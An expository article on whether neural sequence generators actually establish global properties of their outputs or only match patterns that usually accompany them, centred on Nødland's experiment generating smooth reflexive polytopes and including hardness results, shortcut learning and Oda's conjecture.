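# Do neural generators compute global properties or reproduce patterns that usually accompany them?

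## What it means for a generated object to satisfy a global property

A generator is a trained model, today usually a neural network, that fits a distribution to a large set of examples and samples new objects from it. The objects may be sentences, images, street maps, molecules or geometric solids. Many are useful only if the object as a whole has some property. For example, a railway loop has to close, and a list of inequalities meant to describe a solid has to enclose a bounded region. Generators often produce objects that meet such requirements, although most generators have no component that tests for them.

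A network that generates a valid object may have carried out a computation that amounts to establishing the property, or it may have reproduced easily computed regularities that all valid objects show and that are often enough to make the object valid. Nødland (2021), in *Measuring global properties of neural generative model outputs via generating mathematical objects*, made this difference testable by training networks on geometric objects whose properties software can decide exactly. His motivation was a familiar kind of failure in which each part of the output looks right but the whole is wrong, such as a generated face with three front teeth or a story in which a character's pronoun changes halfway through.

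### Sampling one token at a time

Most of the generators at issue are sequence models, also called autoregressive models. They write an object as a string of tokens, which may be words, numbers or moves. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, describe the procedure in three steps. The network reads the prefix, meaning the tokens written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The sampler then draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it, and starts again. When it draws a special end token, it stops. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step:

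P(x₁…xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

No step in this loop checks the finished object. Plain sampling also never revises earlier tokens, so a token that makes the object impossible to complete stays in place. Still, the network reads the prefix at every step and could in principle track some global quantity as it generates. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network does this.

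### Global properties, near misses and checkers

Nødland defines global properties by contrast with local-to-global ones. A property is local-to-global if there is some way to cut the object into pieces so that the whole has the property whenever every piece does. His example is grammatical correctness, since a text made of grammatical sentences is grammatical. Narrative coherence is not local-to-global, because coherent passages can add up to an incoherent story. A global property is a property of the whole object that nobody can establish by inspecting its parts separately, given the way the object is written down.

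A toy railway illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a set contains straight pieces of one length and curved pieces that each turn the track 45° left or right, and a layout is an ordered list of pieces. A layout is valid if it closes, meaning that the last piece ends where the first began and points the same way, even if the track crosses itself. Any two pieces fit together, so every joint in every layout is sound.

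A necessary condition is something every valid object has, though invalid objects may have it too. For the railway to form a closed loop, its turns must add up to a multiple of 360°. Eight left curves meet this condition and make a circle. Adding one straight piece between two of the curves leaves the total turn unchanged, but the track now ends one straight length away from its start. Such an object is a near miss, meaning that it has the simple patterns of a valid object but lacks the global property.

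A sufficient condition guarantees the property wherever it holds. For example, a track layout always closes if it consists of a run of pieces that turns through 180° in total, followed by the same run again. The second copy starts in the opposite direction and exactly undoes the displacement of the first. This condition is not necessary, because many closed layouts have two halves that differ.

A checker is a separate procedure that decides whether a finished object has the property. For the railway, it keeps track of position and heading along the list and compares the end with the start. Other properties take more work to confirm, but a certificate, which is a short piece of extra data, can reduce that work.

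If each of six nodes in a graph has edges to exactly two others, the graph may be one connected ring of six or two separate rings of three. Counting each node's neighbours, and then each neighbour's neighbours, gives the same results in both graphs. Checking whether a node's two neighbours share an edge would distinguish these graphs, but it would not distinguish one ring of eight from two rings of four. A checker for connectedness has to follow edges through the whole graph. Someone who already has a certificate, such as an ordering of the nodes in which each one shares an edge with the next, can confirm those edges instead of searching.

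### Locality depends on the representation

Whether a property counts as global depends on how the object is written. A polytope generalizes polygons and flat-faced solids to any dimension. One standard way to write a polytope is as a list of rows, where each row w stands for an inequality 1 + w·x ≥ 0 that all points x of the polytope satisfy. In the definition Nødland uses, a polytope of dimension d whose corners all have whole-number coordinates is smooth if exactly d edges leave each corner and the matrix formed from the shortest whole-number vectors along those edges has determinant +1 or −1.

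Checking smoothness means repeating one small, local test at each corner, but the rows do not list the corners. A corner is a point where at least d of the inequalities become equalities while all the others still hold, so which rows meet at a corner depends on the entire list.

For example, in the plane, the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1) describe a square of side 2 with one corner cut off, and all five corners pass the test. Changing one entry in the last row, to make it (2, 1), rotates that row's line so that it passes through the square's corner at (−1, 1). The determinant there becomes 2 in absolute value, so the test fails, even though the two rows that originally defined that corner are unchanged.

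How hard a property is to check depends on the representation. Whether a polytope's corners have whole-number coordinates can be read directly from a list of corners, but with inequalities the corners must be computed first. Nødland also points out that each matrix in his data can validly be read in two ways, because the rows that give the inequalities of one polytope are also, when taken as points, the corners of a second polytope, its dual. The training data doesn't indicate which of the two a network should produce, so even if a network computed something geometric, it would not be obvious which polytope the computation was about.

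### Four routes to a valid object

The simplest way to produce valid objects is to memorise them. Comparing outputs with the training set catches exact copies but can miss copies that are written differently. For example, if a railway loop is written as a list of pieces, starting from a different piece changes the list but not the loop.

A generator may instead match necessary patterns. It learns that turns add up to 360° and that straight pieces facing one way tend to have partners facing the other way, and layouts with enough of these features close fairly often. Nødland suspects that his networks work like this, and that enough such patterns might yield valid objects reliably without any verification. *Infinite Worlds from One Example* (2026) cites a related finding by Kamb and Ganguli about diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise in steps. They found that convolutional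 diffusion models sample mosaics of training patches that agree with their neighbours. Such a model approximates a local generator, in which each part of the output depends only on inputs within a fixed distance, and local generators provably cannot satisfy some constraints.

A network can also follow a construction that ensures the property. If it has learned to lay a half-turn and then repeat it, it produces a closed loop every time. The product of two smooth polytopes is smooth, so a generator that takes products of known smooth polytopes always produces smooth ones. A theorem guarantees these results, but the network need not represent the theorem; it only has to copy accurately. Such a network relies on more than a correlation, though it would be generous to say that it computed closure.

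Finally, a network can fit local data so accurately that the global property comes along with the fit. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a clean example with a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus is the set of points where the function

F(x, y, z) = (R − √(x² + y²))² + z² − r²

equals zero, with R = 2.0 and r = 0.7. F is negative inside the tube and positive outside it. Freeborn trained a small network with 4,481 parameters to predict F from the three coordinates, using 262,144 points on a regular grid. Each training example was one point and one number, with no information about holes. A standard procedure called marching cubes then extracted the surface where the network's output is zero. The result was a single closed connected surface with Euler characteristic 0, a count of corners minus edges plus faces, which corresponds to genus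 1, meaning exactly one hole.

This works because the fit has a margin for error. Along the axis through the hole, F is never below 3.51, so plugging the hole would take an error of more than 3.51 somewhere on the axis. Along the circle at the core of the tube, F is −0.49, so cutting the tube would take an error of at least 0.49 there. A moderately good fit therefore preserves the hole. It could still leave small stray bubbles near the surface, where F is close to zero, but none appeared in the extraction. Smoothness of a polytope has no comparable margin, as the change from (1, 1) to (2, 1) showed.

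Freeborn interprets the result as a form of structural understanding, in a deliberately thin sense that requires no concept of a hole. This use of "understanding" is reasonable, but the network does not output the genus, which a separate procedure computed afterwards. The network also learned only one surface, which is easier than sampling many different valid ones.

A network can fit local transitions accurately without learning the global property. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions lead from one state to another under a rule, such as that "right" always undoes "left". They held out a tenth of one action's transitions, which could all be deduced from the rest and the rule. For example, if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from 1 to 2. Networks trained in the usual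 way, to predict each next state with the intermediate states visible, fitted the transitions they saw but got under 1% of the held-out ones right. Training on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden from the input raised accuracy on the held-out transitions to 96%, averaged over three kinds of rule. Neither method taught the networks that repeating one action a fixed number of times leads back to the starting state.

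On the torus, a continuous function's values at neighbouring grid points constrain its values between them, so the data determine how to fill the gaps. Entries in a transition table do not constrain one another in this way. Detkov and Thomson show for a simple linear version that some transformations destroy the rule without changing the ordinary training loss, so a perfect fit gives no reason to expect the model to have learned the rule.

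### Why generating is not verifying

Objects with a given property can be very hard to sample even when the property is quick to check. The difficulty is in determining which prefixes can be completed to a valid object. Suppose a sequence model can emit every valid object and never emits an invalid one. At each step, it must give a token positive probability if some valid object begins with the prefix plus that token, and zero probability otherwise. Its probabilities therefore encode whether any possible continuation would produce a valid object.

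For the railway with a limit on the number of pieces, the answer is manageable to compute, because position, heading and pieces left are all that matters about the prefix. For some other properties, nobody expects an efficient way to compute the answer. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved that there are sets of strings whose membership is easy to check, but for which no standard autoregressive model can generate exactly the strings in the set, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the strings. This holds however much data and computation go into training the model. Their proof rests on a standard but unproved assumption about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

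Kim and colleagues give a compact version under the better-known assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method of solution. They consider strings made of a logical formula, a separator and a proposed assignment of true (1) or false (0) to its variables. One of their formulas reads

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

The assignment 1 1 0 satisfies the formula and 0 1 0 does not, as substitution shows. An efficient sequence model that could emit all the valid strings of this form and no others would also solve satisfiability, a standard hard problem. Run on a formula followed by the separator, the model would give those tokens probabilities whose product is positive if some assignment satisfies the formula and zero if none does. This product can be computed efficiently, so no such model exists if P ≠ NP.

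P ≠ NP itself remains open. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in it at 96%, up one percentage point after AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November 2026. In practice, the theorem's scope matters more than this uncertainty. The theorem establishes that some easily checked properties are out of reach, for long strings and in the worst case, but not whether smoothness or any other particular property is among them. It also concerns only error-free generation. An ordinary softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, as Kim and colleagues note, so a plain network always has some chance of error.

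The order of writing also matters. A sampler that first writes the assignment, which is in effect the certificate, and then adds only clauses that the assignment satisfies can reach every valid pair without getting stuck. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that models with hidden variables can cover any set in NP. However, computing the probability of a finished string then becomes hard.

A generator may also be required to produce valid objects in the right proportions. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show that this can be intractable even for a constraint as simple as a fixed length. Their proof uses a model that writes m random bits, stops at once if the bits satisfy a given formula, and otherwise adds one more symbol before stopping. The probability that it stops at the shorter length equals the number of satisfying assignments divided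 by 2ᵐ, so computing it means counting those assignments. Pachet and Roy connect results like this with a familiar near miss, a line of verse that is one syllable too long. Worst-case hardness is at most consistent with such errors, since counting to twelve is easy.

A generator can satisfy a global property by producing only objects from an easy family. Kim and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model that always emits the same valid string. The railway generator that repeats its half-turns is a less extreme example, since it never fails but also never produces a loop with two different halves. Describing a generator therefore requires both its validity rate, which is the share of its outputs that a checker accepts, and its coverage, which is the share of all valid objects that it can produce. Researchers can measure coverage directly only where they know the full list of valid objects.

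With a checker to hand, the obvious remedy for errors is to sample repeatedly and discard whatever fails. If the validity rate is v, this takes 1/v attempts on average. Kim and colleagues derive an identity that shows what the remedy does and does not repair. Let g be the ideal distribution, meaning the original model restricted to valid objects with their relative probabilities intact. Let a′ be the generator actually in use and g′ the distribution of its outputs after the checker has removed the failures. Then

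KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log v

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The last term is the cost of wasted attempts. The term KL(g ‖ g′) is the distortion that remains among the valid objects, and it becomes infinite if the generator can never produce some object that g contains. A checker removes bad objects, but it cannot supply missing ones.

### Shortcut learning

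Researchers encountered a version of the pattern-matching problem earlier in classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to inputs. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many of these failures under the name "shortcut learning" and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

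The usual example of a shortcut is a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the network can score well by looking at the background, but it then mislabels a landbird standing in front of a lake. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to the intended task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Training rarely specifies how a network should solve a task, and the network tends to use whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn.

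According to the same survey, most methods for finding and removing shortcuts address image classification. The usual remedies alter the dataset or the training, and they do not carry over directly to large pretrained generative models. Many methods also depend on examples where the shortcut and the right answer disagree, such as the landbird by the lake, so they fail when every sample contains the shortcut.

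A generator trained only on valid objects sees examples that meet every necessary condition, and no near misses to show that those conditions are insufficient. For a generator, a shortcut is an easily computed pattern that correlates with the property and that the model relies on instead of the property itself. The pattern may be correct but incomplete. Turns that add up to 360° are part of what makes a railway close, and a generator that ignored them would do worse, whereas water behind a bird is irrelevant to what the bird is. A high validity rate cannot reveal such a shortcut, so the evidence has to come from whether invalid outputs keep the pattern while lacking the property.

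## An experiment with eight-dimensional polytopes

Nødland, who worked at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reported his experiment in May 2021. He trained three small networks to write polytopes as lists of whole numbers, sampled 1,000 polytopes from each, and used algebra software to check which were valid. In eight dimensions, the best network produced 404 valid polytopes, while a baseline that used only local token frequencies produced 2. He presented a shorter account with the same results, *Generating Reflexive Polytopes via Sequence Modeling*, at a workshop in 2022.

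### The properties of a hexagon

Every polytope in the training data is compact, lattice, reflexive, smooth and normal. A hexagon that Nødland uses as an example has all five properties. Its corners are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), and its inequalities, written as rows, are

(0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (1, −1), (−1, 1)

The row (1, −1), for instance, stands for 1 + x − y ≥ 0.

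A finite list of such inequalities describes a polyhedron. For a polyhedron, compact means bounded, and a bounded polyhedron is called a polytope. Without the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hexagon would extend forever towards the lower left.

A lattice polyhedron has whole-number coordinates at every corner. Whole numbers in the rows do not guarantee this. For example, changing the row (−1, 0) to (−2, 0) moves the hexagon's right-hand side from x = 1 to x = 1/2, which creates corners at (1/2, 1) and (1/2, −1/2).

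A lattice polytope with the origin in its interior is reflexive if its dual is also a lattice polytope. The corners of the dual are the rows, which here contain only whole numbers, so any bounded lattice polytope in this format is reflexive.

A polygon is smooth if, at every corner, the shortest whole-number vectors along the two edges have determinant 1 or −1. From (1, 0), the hexagon's edges lead to (1, 1) and (0, −1). The shortest whole-number vectors along them are (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose determinant is 1. The other five corners also give 1 or −1, so the hexagon is smooth.

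A lattice polytope is normal if, for every whole number k, each whole-number point in the polytope scaled up by a factor of k is a sum of k whole-number points in the original. For example, the hexagon scaled up by a factor of 2 contains (2, 1), which is (1, 0) + (1, 1).

All lattice polygons are normal, but some three-dimensional lattice polytopes are not. *Is there a smooth lattice polytope which does not have the integer decomposition property?* (Hofscheier and Kasprzyk, 2025) describes a family of tetrahedra that includes the one with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2). Scaled up by a factor of 2, this tetrahedron contains the point (1, 1, 1). The only whole-number points in the original are its corners, whose third coordinates are 0 or 2, so no two of them add up to (1, 1, 1).

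### A complete list of examples

Each dimension has finitely many smooth reflexive polytopes, if polytopes that differ only by a change of coordinates count as one. Mikkel Øbro developed an algorithm that lists them all, and Paffenholz's *Smooth Reflexive Lattice Polytopes* provides the complete lists for dimensions 3 to 9. Nødland used the lists for dimension 7 (72,256 polytopes) and dimension 8 (749,892 polytopes). He treated each matrix entry as one token, which gave a vocabulary of about 30 tokens, with 0 the most common. The longest sequence had 169 tokens in dimension 7 and 219 in dimension 8.

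Complete lists rule out unrepresentative training data as the cause of a network's errors. Every fully correct output must also match a polytope on the list, although its rows may be in a different order and its coordinates may be changed by any whole-number matrix with determinant 1 or −1. Adding the first coordinate to the second, for example, turns the row (1, 0) into (1, 1). Software can identify which listed polytope an output matches, so researchers can measure how much a network has memorised. However, a network trained on the whole list cannot produce a correct polytope that is new.

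The properties are also easy to break. One eight-dimensional polytope in the data has eight rows with a single −1, each in a different column, and three further rows, which stand for these inequalities:

1 − x₅ + x₆ + x₈ ≥ 0

1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 4x₆ + x₇ + x₈ ≥ 0

1 + x₅ − x₈ ≥ 0

Changing the seventh entry of the last row from 0 to 1 adds x₇ to the last inequality. The polytope remains bounded but gains a corner at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −3/2, 1/2), so it is no longer a lattice polytope. It also loses reflexivity, smoothness and normality.

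To find out how often this happens, Nødland drew 1,000 polytopes at random from the data and changed one entry in each, turning a 0 into ±1 or a ±1 into 0. Only 147 kept all the properties.

### Three networks and a local baseline

Two of the networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read tokens one at a time and keep a fixed-size summary of what they have read. One had a single layer and the other had two, with 256 units per layer. The third was a transformer, which can draw directly on every earlier token. It had four layers, and Nødland chose its size to roughly match the two-layer LSTM's, which works out at about 0.8 million weights.

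The models were tiny even by 2021 standards. Nødland trained all of them on one graphics card in about 110 hours. He did not tune them for performance, because a very strong model might memorise such a small dataset. Checking 1,000 eight-dimensional outputs took about six hours on an ordinary processor.

The baseline picks each token according to how often it followed the preceding ten tokens in the training data. An eight-dimensional row takes nine tokens (eight entries and a line break), so the ten-token window reaches back only to the entry directly above and the one to its left. The plain baseline could not track how many rows it had written, and its lists ended too early. Nødland fixed this by adding the row number to the line-break token. The baseline then could not stop before the ninth row, and nine is also the smallest number of inequalities that can enclose a region in eight dimensions.

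### How many outputs were valid

The table gives the number of polyhedra with each property, out of 1,000 in each column. The last column shows the real polytopes after one entry was changed.

| Property | One-layer LSTM | Two-layer LSTM | Transformer | Baseline | Real, one entry changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All properties | 238 | 260 | 404 | 2 | 147 |
| Compact | 827 | 840 | 909 | 21 | 851 |
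| Lattice | 712 | 722 | 832 | 412 | 789 |
| Smooth | 270 | 304 | 440 | 178 | 227 |
| Normal | 590 | 613 | 755 | 2 | 642 |

The properties depend on one another. A polyhedron with a fractional corner cannot be smooth, and Nødland counts every unbounded polyhedron as not normal. Mathematicians have established that every smooth reflexive polytope in dimension 8 or below is normal. In this format, therefore, an output has all the properties exactly when it is bounded and smooth. Of the transformer's 909 bounded outputs, 505 were not smooth, so the other 404 had all the properties.

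Smoothness was the hardest property for every network. Of the baseline's 178 smooth outputs, 176 were unbounded. These are weaker evidence of success, because smoothness is a condition on corners and an unbounded region can have few of them. The baseline's lattice count of 412 has the same weakness, since only 2 of those outputs were bounded.

The gap between 2 and 404 shows that the transformer used information from beyond a ten-token window, but not that it computed the properties. An easily computed pattern can also extend over the whole matrix, like the total turn of a railway layout, and a ten-token baseline can't use such patterns. Nødland argues from the one-entry changes that a successful model "has to understand global properties", because the altered matrices still look locally plausible. But a model might choose the right entries using regularities that span many rows, without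 ever testing for smoothness.

The transformer's invalid polytopes look much like the invalid ones among the altered real polytopes. Subtracting the fully valid polytopes from each column leaves 596 failures for the transformer and 853 for the altered polytopes. Of the transformer's failures, 85% were bounded, 72% had whole-number corners and 59% were normal, compared with 83%, 75% and 58% of the altered polytopes' failures. The two LSTMs' failures were less often bounded (77% and 78%) and less often normal (46% and 48%). Only 2% of the baseline's failures were bounded.

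On these counts, the transformer's typical failure resembles a real polytope with one wrong entry. A network that gets nearly every entry right but can't catch its occasional mistakes would fail this way, although other kinds of error could produce similar percentages. An eight-dimensional polytope has at least 72 entries, so plain sampling has many chances to get one wrong. If errors were independent and any single error made the output fail, a 40% success rate would require nearly 99% of the entries to be right.

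### Writing the corners instead

A polytope can also be written as a list of its corners. A network that writes whole-number corners always produces a bounded lattice polytope, so only reflexivity, smoothness and normality can fail. But the lists are much longer, and the longest in dimension 7 has more than 3,000 tokens. So Nødland kept only the 39,737 seven-dimensional polytopes with fewer than 800 tokens in this format, and trained a transformer and a two-layer LSTM on them in both formats.

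The transformer produced 285 fully correct polytopes per 1,000 from lists of corners and 547 from lists of inequalities, while the two-layer LSTM fell from 216 to 7. Longer sequences are an obvious reason for the drop, and they would be particularly hard for an LSTM, which has to compress everything it has written into a fixed-size summary. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the representation, but it does show that guaranteeing two of the properties is not enough to make the others easy.

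The choice of polytopes also affected the success rate. In a separate run, Nødland trained a transformer on inequalities for a random half of the seven-dimensional list, about 36,000 polytopes. It produced 319 correct outputs per 1,000, compared with 547 for the transformer trained on a similar number of polytopes with short corner lists. A validity rate from this experiment therefore depends on both the network and the family of polytopes, and is not a general measure of geometric ability.

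### The search for a counterexample to Oda's conjecture

Nødland wanted, in part, to refute Oda's conjecture, which says that every smooth lattice polytope is normal. Tadao Oda posed this as a question in 1997. Much of the literature refers to the integer decomposition property instead of normality, and the two are the same for smooth polytopes, as Tu (2025) explains in *Oda's conjecture for reflexive polytopes*.

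Random smooth polytopes are difficult to construct, so it is hard to search for a counterexample by trial and error. Bruns (2011), in *The quest for counterexamples in toric geometry*, described programs that generated random smooth polytopes and tested them for normality, but found no counterexample. Nødland hoped that a neural generator could supply more candidates, but there was no large collection of arbitrary smooth polytopes to train it on.

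The existing collections contained only reflexive polytopes, and in these dimensions every smooth reflexive polytope is normal. A counterexample would therefore have to be smooth but not reflexive. Every bounded lattice polytope in the inequality format is reflexive, so the search could use only the networks that wrote corners. Of the 2,000 outputs Nødland reported for those networks, exactly one was smooth but not reflexive, so the experiment barely tested the conjecture. That polytope was normal. For future work, Nødland suggested training a network first on lattice polytopes that are not normal and then on smooth ones.

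In the inequality format, the networks trained on eight-dimensional data, including those trained on only half of it, generated 3,842 bounded lattice polytopes. Unexpectedly, every one was normal. Of these, 2,148 were not smooth, so the known theorem about smooth reflexive polytopes does not explain why they were normal, and many reflexive polytopes are not normal. Nødland wondered whether there is a mathematical reason that lattice polytopes resembling smooth reflexive ones are normal, and whether finding it might help prove Oda's conjecture. When the transformer generated lists of corners, 590 of its 1,000 outputs were not normal, but those outputs did not have to be reflexive.

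In December 2025, Hofscheier and Kasprzyk described Oda's question as "still wide open", with no consensus about the likely answer. The three-dimensional case was settled in 2026. In *Integer decomposition property of three-dimensional smooth polytopes*, Curtis and Liu (2026) credit AI with the first proof, which appears in a paper by the mathematician Mateusz Michałek, and give a shorter proof that uses one idea from it.

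In three dimensions, it is enough to consider the polytope doubled in size. Let 2x be a whole-number point of the doubled polytope, so x lies in the original polytope P. The task is to write 2x as the sum of two whole-number points of P. Both points must also lie in the mirror image of P through x, so it is enough to find one whole-number point where P and its mirror image overlap. Curtis and Liu treat points x close to a face of P separately. For all others, they show that the overlap has a width of at least 4 in every whole-number direction. By a known theorem, a three-dimensional convex body with no whole-number point has a width of at most 3.972 in some such direction. The overlap is always wider than this, so it contains a whole-number point.

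The general conjecture remains open in four or more dimensions. *Integrality, smoothness and normality bounds for cube-truncated Hadamard simplices* (Lebedev, 2026) proves that all smooth members of one family of suspected counterexamples are normal, which rules that family out. The results were verified in the proof checker Lean.

Tu explains why a search for counterexamples to Oda's conjecture can be limited to reflexive polytopes. Every smooth polytope is a face of some smooth reflexive polytope in a higher dimension, and every face of a normal polytope is normal. If the conjecture is false, it therefore has a reflexive counterexample, which must have at least nine dimensions. Complete lists of reflexive polytopes would be of little use as training data for finding it, since any list for the right dimension would already contain the counterexample, and software could find it there without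 a generator.

### How much the networks memorised

None of the 902 correct outputs from the three networks trained on the full eight-dimensional list exactly copied a training example, but some contained the same rows as a training example in a different order: 36 of 238 for the one-layer LSTM, 58 of 260 for the two-layer LSTM and 77 of 404 for the transformer. This is far more than one would expect if the networks chose coordinates at random. The matches could be a sign of memorisation, but they could also arise because Øbro's algorithm writes polytopes in a systematic way. A network that had learned its conventions would often produce the same rows without having stored that polytope, so Nødland draws no firm conclusion from these counts.

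Nødland obtained better evidence by training on a random half of each list. The correct outputs should come overwhelmingly from that half if a network mostly repeats what it has memorised, but split about evenly between the halves if it has learned something that applies equally to the whole list. In dimension 8, matching one output to the list took about a day, so he counted only outputs whose rows were a reordering of a listed polytope's rows. Of these, the training half accounted for 15 of 28 from the one-layer LSTM, 16 of 37 from the two-layer LSTM and 42 of 73 from the transformer.

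In dimension 7 a match took about an hour, and he traced all 319 correct outputs of the transformer. Of these, 179 came from the training half, or 56%. Suppose that a share m of the correct outputs was memorised and the rest split evenly between the halves. Then

m + (1 − m)/2 = 0.56

which gives m = 0.12, so about 12% of the correct outputs were memorised. With only 319 outputs, the sampling error is large, and a 95% interval for m runs from about 1% to 23%. The estimate also assumes that an output not stored in memory is equally likely to fall in either half. A network that had absorbed regularities peculiar to its training half would favour that half even without memorising whole polytopes, and the true figure would then be lower.

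With half the data, the transformer's fully correct outputs in dimension 8 fell from 404 to 361 and its smooth ones from 440 to 396. The bounded count barely changed, from 909 to 908, and the lattice count rose from 832 to 851. Nødland infers that more data helps with the harder properties but not with the easier ones. The one-layer LSTM's results fit this inference less well, since it did worse on every property with half the data. Nødland reports only a single run of each network.

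Memorisation can therefore explain only a minority of the transformer's successes in dimension 7. However, the random split left close relatives of the held-out polytopes in the training half. If a held-out polytope is a product of smaller ones, the training half probably contains other products of the same factors. A network could produce many held-out polytopes by recombining familiar blocks of rows or, as Nødland guessed, by following necessary patterns such as the signs in each column.

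## Does a sign pattern explain why the polytopes are compact?

Between 83% and 91% of the outputs from the three eight-dimensional networks were compact, although nothing in the training tested for compactness. Nødland doubts that the networks compute this property or any of the others. He argues that the best known methods for deciding whether all corners have whole-number coordinates are complicated, and that a test for smoothness also requires computing a determinant at every corner. He thinks the networks more likely rely on "vague heuristic observations that correlate with the properties".

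His one worked example concerns compactness. In a bounded region every variable has an upper and a lower limit, so its coefficients, which form one column of the matrix, must include at least one positive and one negative number. To meet this necessary condition, a network writing an eight-dimensional matrix would have to keep track of only 16 yes-or-no facts, two for each column. The ten-token baseline cannot do even this, and few of its outputs were bounded.

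Nødland supposes that similar patterns exist for the other properties, but he gives no example for smoothness, where the networks failed most often. His 2022 workshop paper omits the hypothesis.

### What the sign pattern rules out

The origin always lies in the region, because it satisfies 1 + w·x ≥ 0 for every row w. At distance t from the origin in direction u, the left-hand side of each inequality is 1 + t(w·u). If w·u is zero or positive for every row, no inequality ever fails and the region extends forever in that direction. If w·u < 0 for some row, that row's inequality fails once t exceeds 1/|w·u|, so the region is bounded in that direction.

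The region is therefore bounded exactly when no nonzero direction u satisfies w·u ≥ 0 for all rows. (If every direction has a row that ends the walk, there is also a longest possible walk, because the stopping distance can't grow without limit over the closed set of directions.) This condition doesn't involve the constant 1, and a lemma in *Beyond Hirsch Conjecture* shows that whether a nonempty region of this kind is bounded depends only on the rows, not on the constants beside them.

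Along a coordinate axis, w·u is one entry of the row, or minus that entry. A negative entry in the first column ends the walk in the direction (1, 0, …, 0), and a positive entry ends it in the opposite direction. In d dimensions, the sign pattern therefore rules out 2d directions (4 in the plane, 16 in eight dimensions) but does not constrain the directions in between.

Four rows are enough for a near miss:

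(−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1)

Removing (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the rows of the hexagon in the previous section leaves four rows. Both columns still contain a positive and a negative entry, but the products of the four rows with u = (−1, −1) are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the region is unbounded in that direction. Its three corners, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), all pass the smoothness test. The region is therefore a smooth lattice polyhedron but is unbounded, like nearly all of the baseline's smooth outputs.

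The sign pattern also depends on the choice of coordinates. Adding the first column of the near miss to the second makes the second column −1, −1, 0, 0, which has no positive entry. The region is the same, but in the new coordinates it fails the pattern. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (Mondal, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma that amounts to the full condition. For rows that span the space, both signs must occur along every direction, not only along the axes. For whole-number matrices, a region is bounded exactly when the sign pattern holds in every whole-number coordinate system. This is because an unbounded region always has an escape direction with whole-number entries, and some change of coordinates makes that direction an axis.

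This defines what it means to have "enough" patterns. A network could also track the signs of sums and differences of columns, which would cover all 6,560 eight-dimensional directions whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, but this would still not guarantee boundedness. In the plane, the rows (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (1, 0) have both signs along all eight such directions, but the region is unbounded along (2, 1). Each further direction adds another necessary condition, and for matrices of limited size with limited entries, having both signs along every direction in some finite list is equivalent to boundedness. Tests for compactness therefore range from loose to strict, with no sharp line between a shortcut and the property itself.

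### How much the pattern misses in a real example

The basic pattern does not guarantee compactness. The workshop paper prints a seven-dimensional polytope from the training data with nine rows. Two of them are (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1), six have a single −1 in one of the first six columns, and the last is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6). Changing the row (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) leaves both signs in every column but makes the region unbounded along (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

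This matrix allows 110 one-entry edits of the kind Nødland made to real polytopes, few enough to check by hand, though neither of his papers does so. Of these edits, 49 make the region unbounded. Checking column signs detects only the 13 that delete a column's only positive or only negative entry. The other 36 all turn a 0 into −1, which can open an oblique direction without removing any sign. A checker that looked only at column signs would therefore accept 97 matrices, including the 36 whose regions are unbounded.

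One matrix cannot represent the whole list. This one has only two more rows than its dimension, which leaves little redundancy, and 55% of its edits keep the polytope bounded, compared with 85% of the edited eight-dimensional polytopes in Nødland's random sample. Still, a network that enforced the sign pattern and set everything else arbitrarily would probably produce many unbounded regions.

### A certificate of boundedness

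Boundedness has a short proof in every case where it holds. If some strictly positive weights make the rows sum to zero, and the rows span the space, then the region is bounded. Suppose the weights are λ₁, …, λₙ and some direction u satisfies wᵢ·u ≥ 0 for every row. Multiplying the weighted sum by u gives

λ₁(w₁·u) + … + λₙ(wₙ·u) = 0

No term on the left is negative, so every term is zero, and u is perpendicular to every row. If the rows span the space, u must be 0. The spanning condition is necessary, because the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) sum to zero but describe an infinite vertical strip.

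Conversely, if the region is bounded, such weights exist, as Mondal and colleagues recall from classical results. Gibor (2025), in *Tighter Bounds for the Randomized Polynomial-Time Simplex Algorithm for Linear Programming*, calls the weights a certificate of boundedness and explains them geometrically. The region is bounded exactly when the origin lies strictly inside the convex hull of the rows, taken as points. In the near miss, the origin lies on the edge of that hull, halfway between (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

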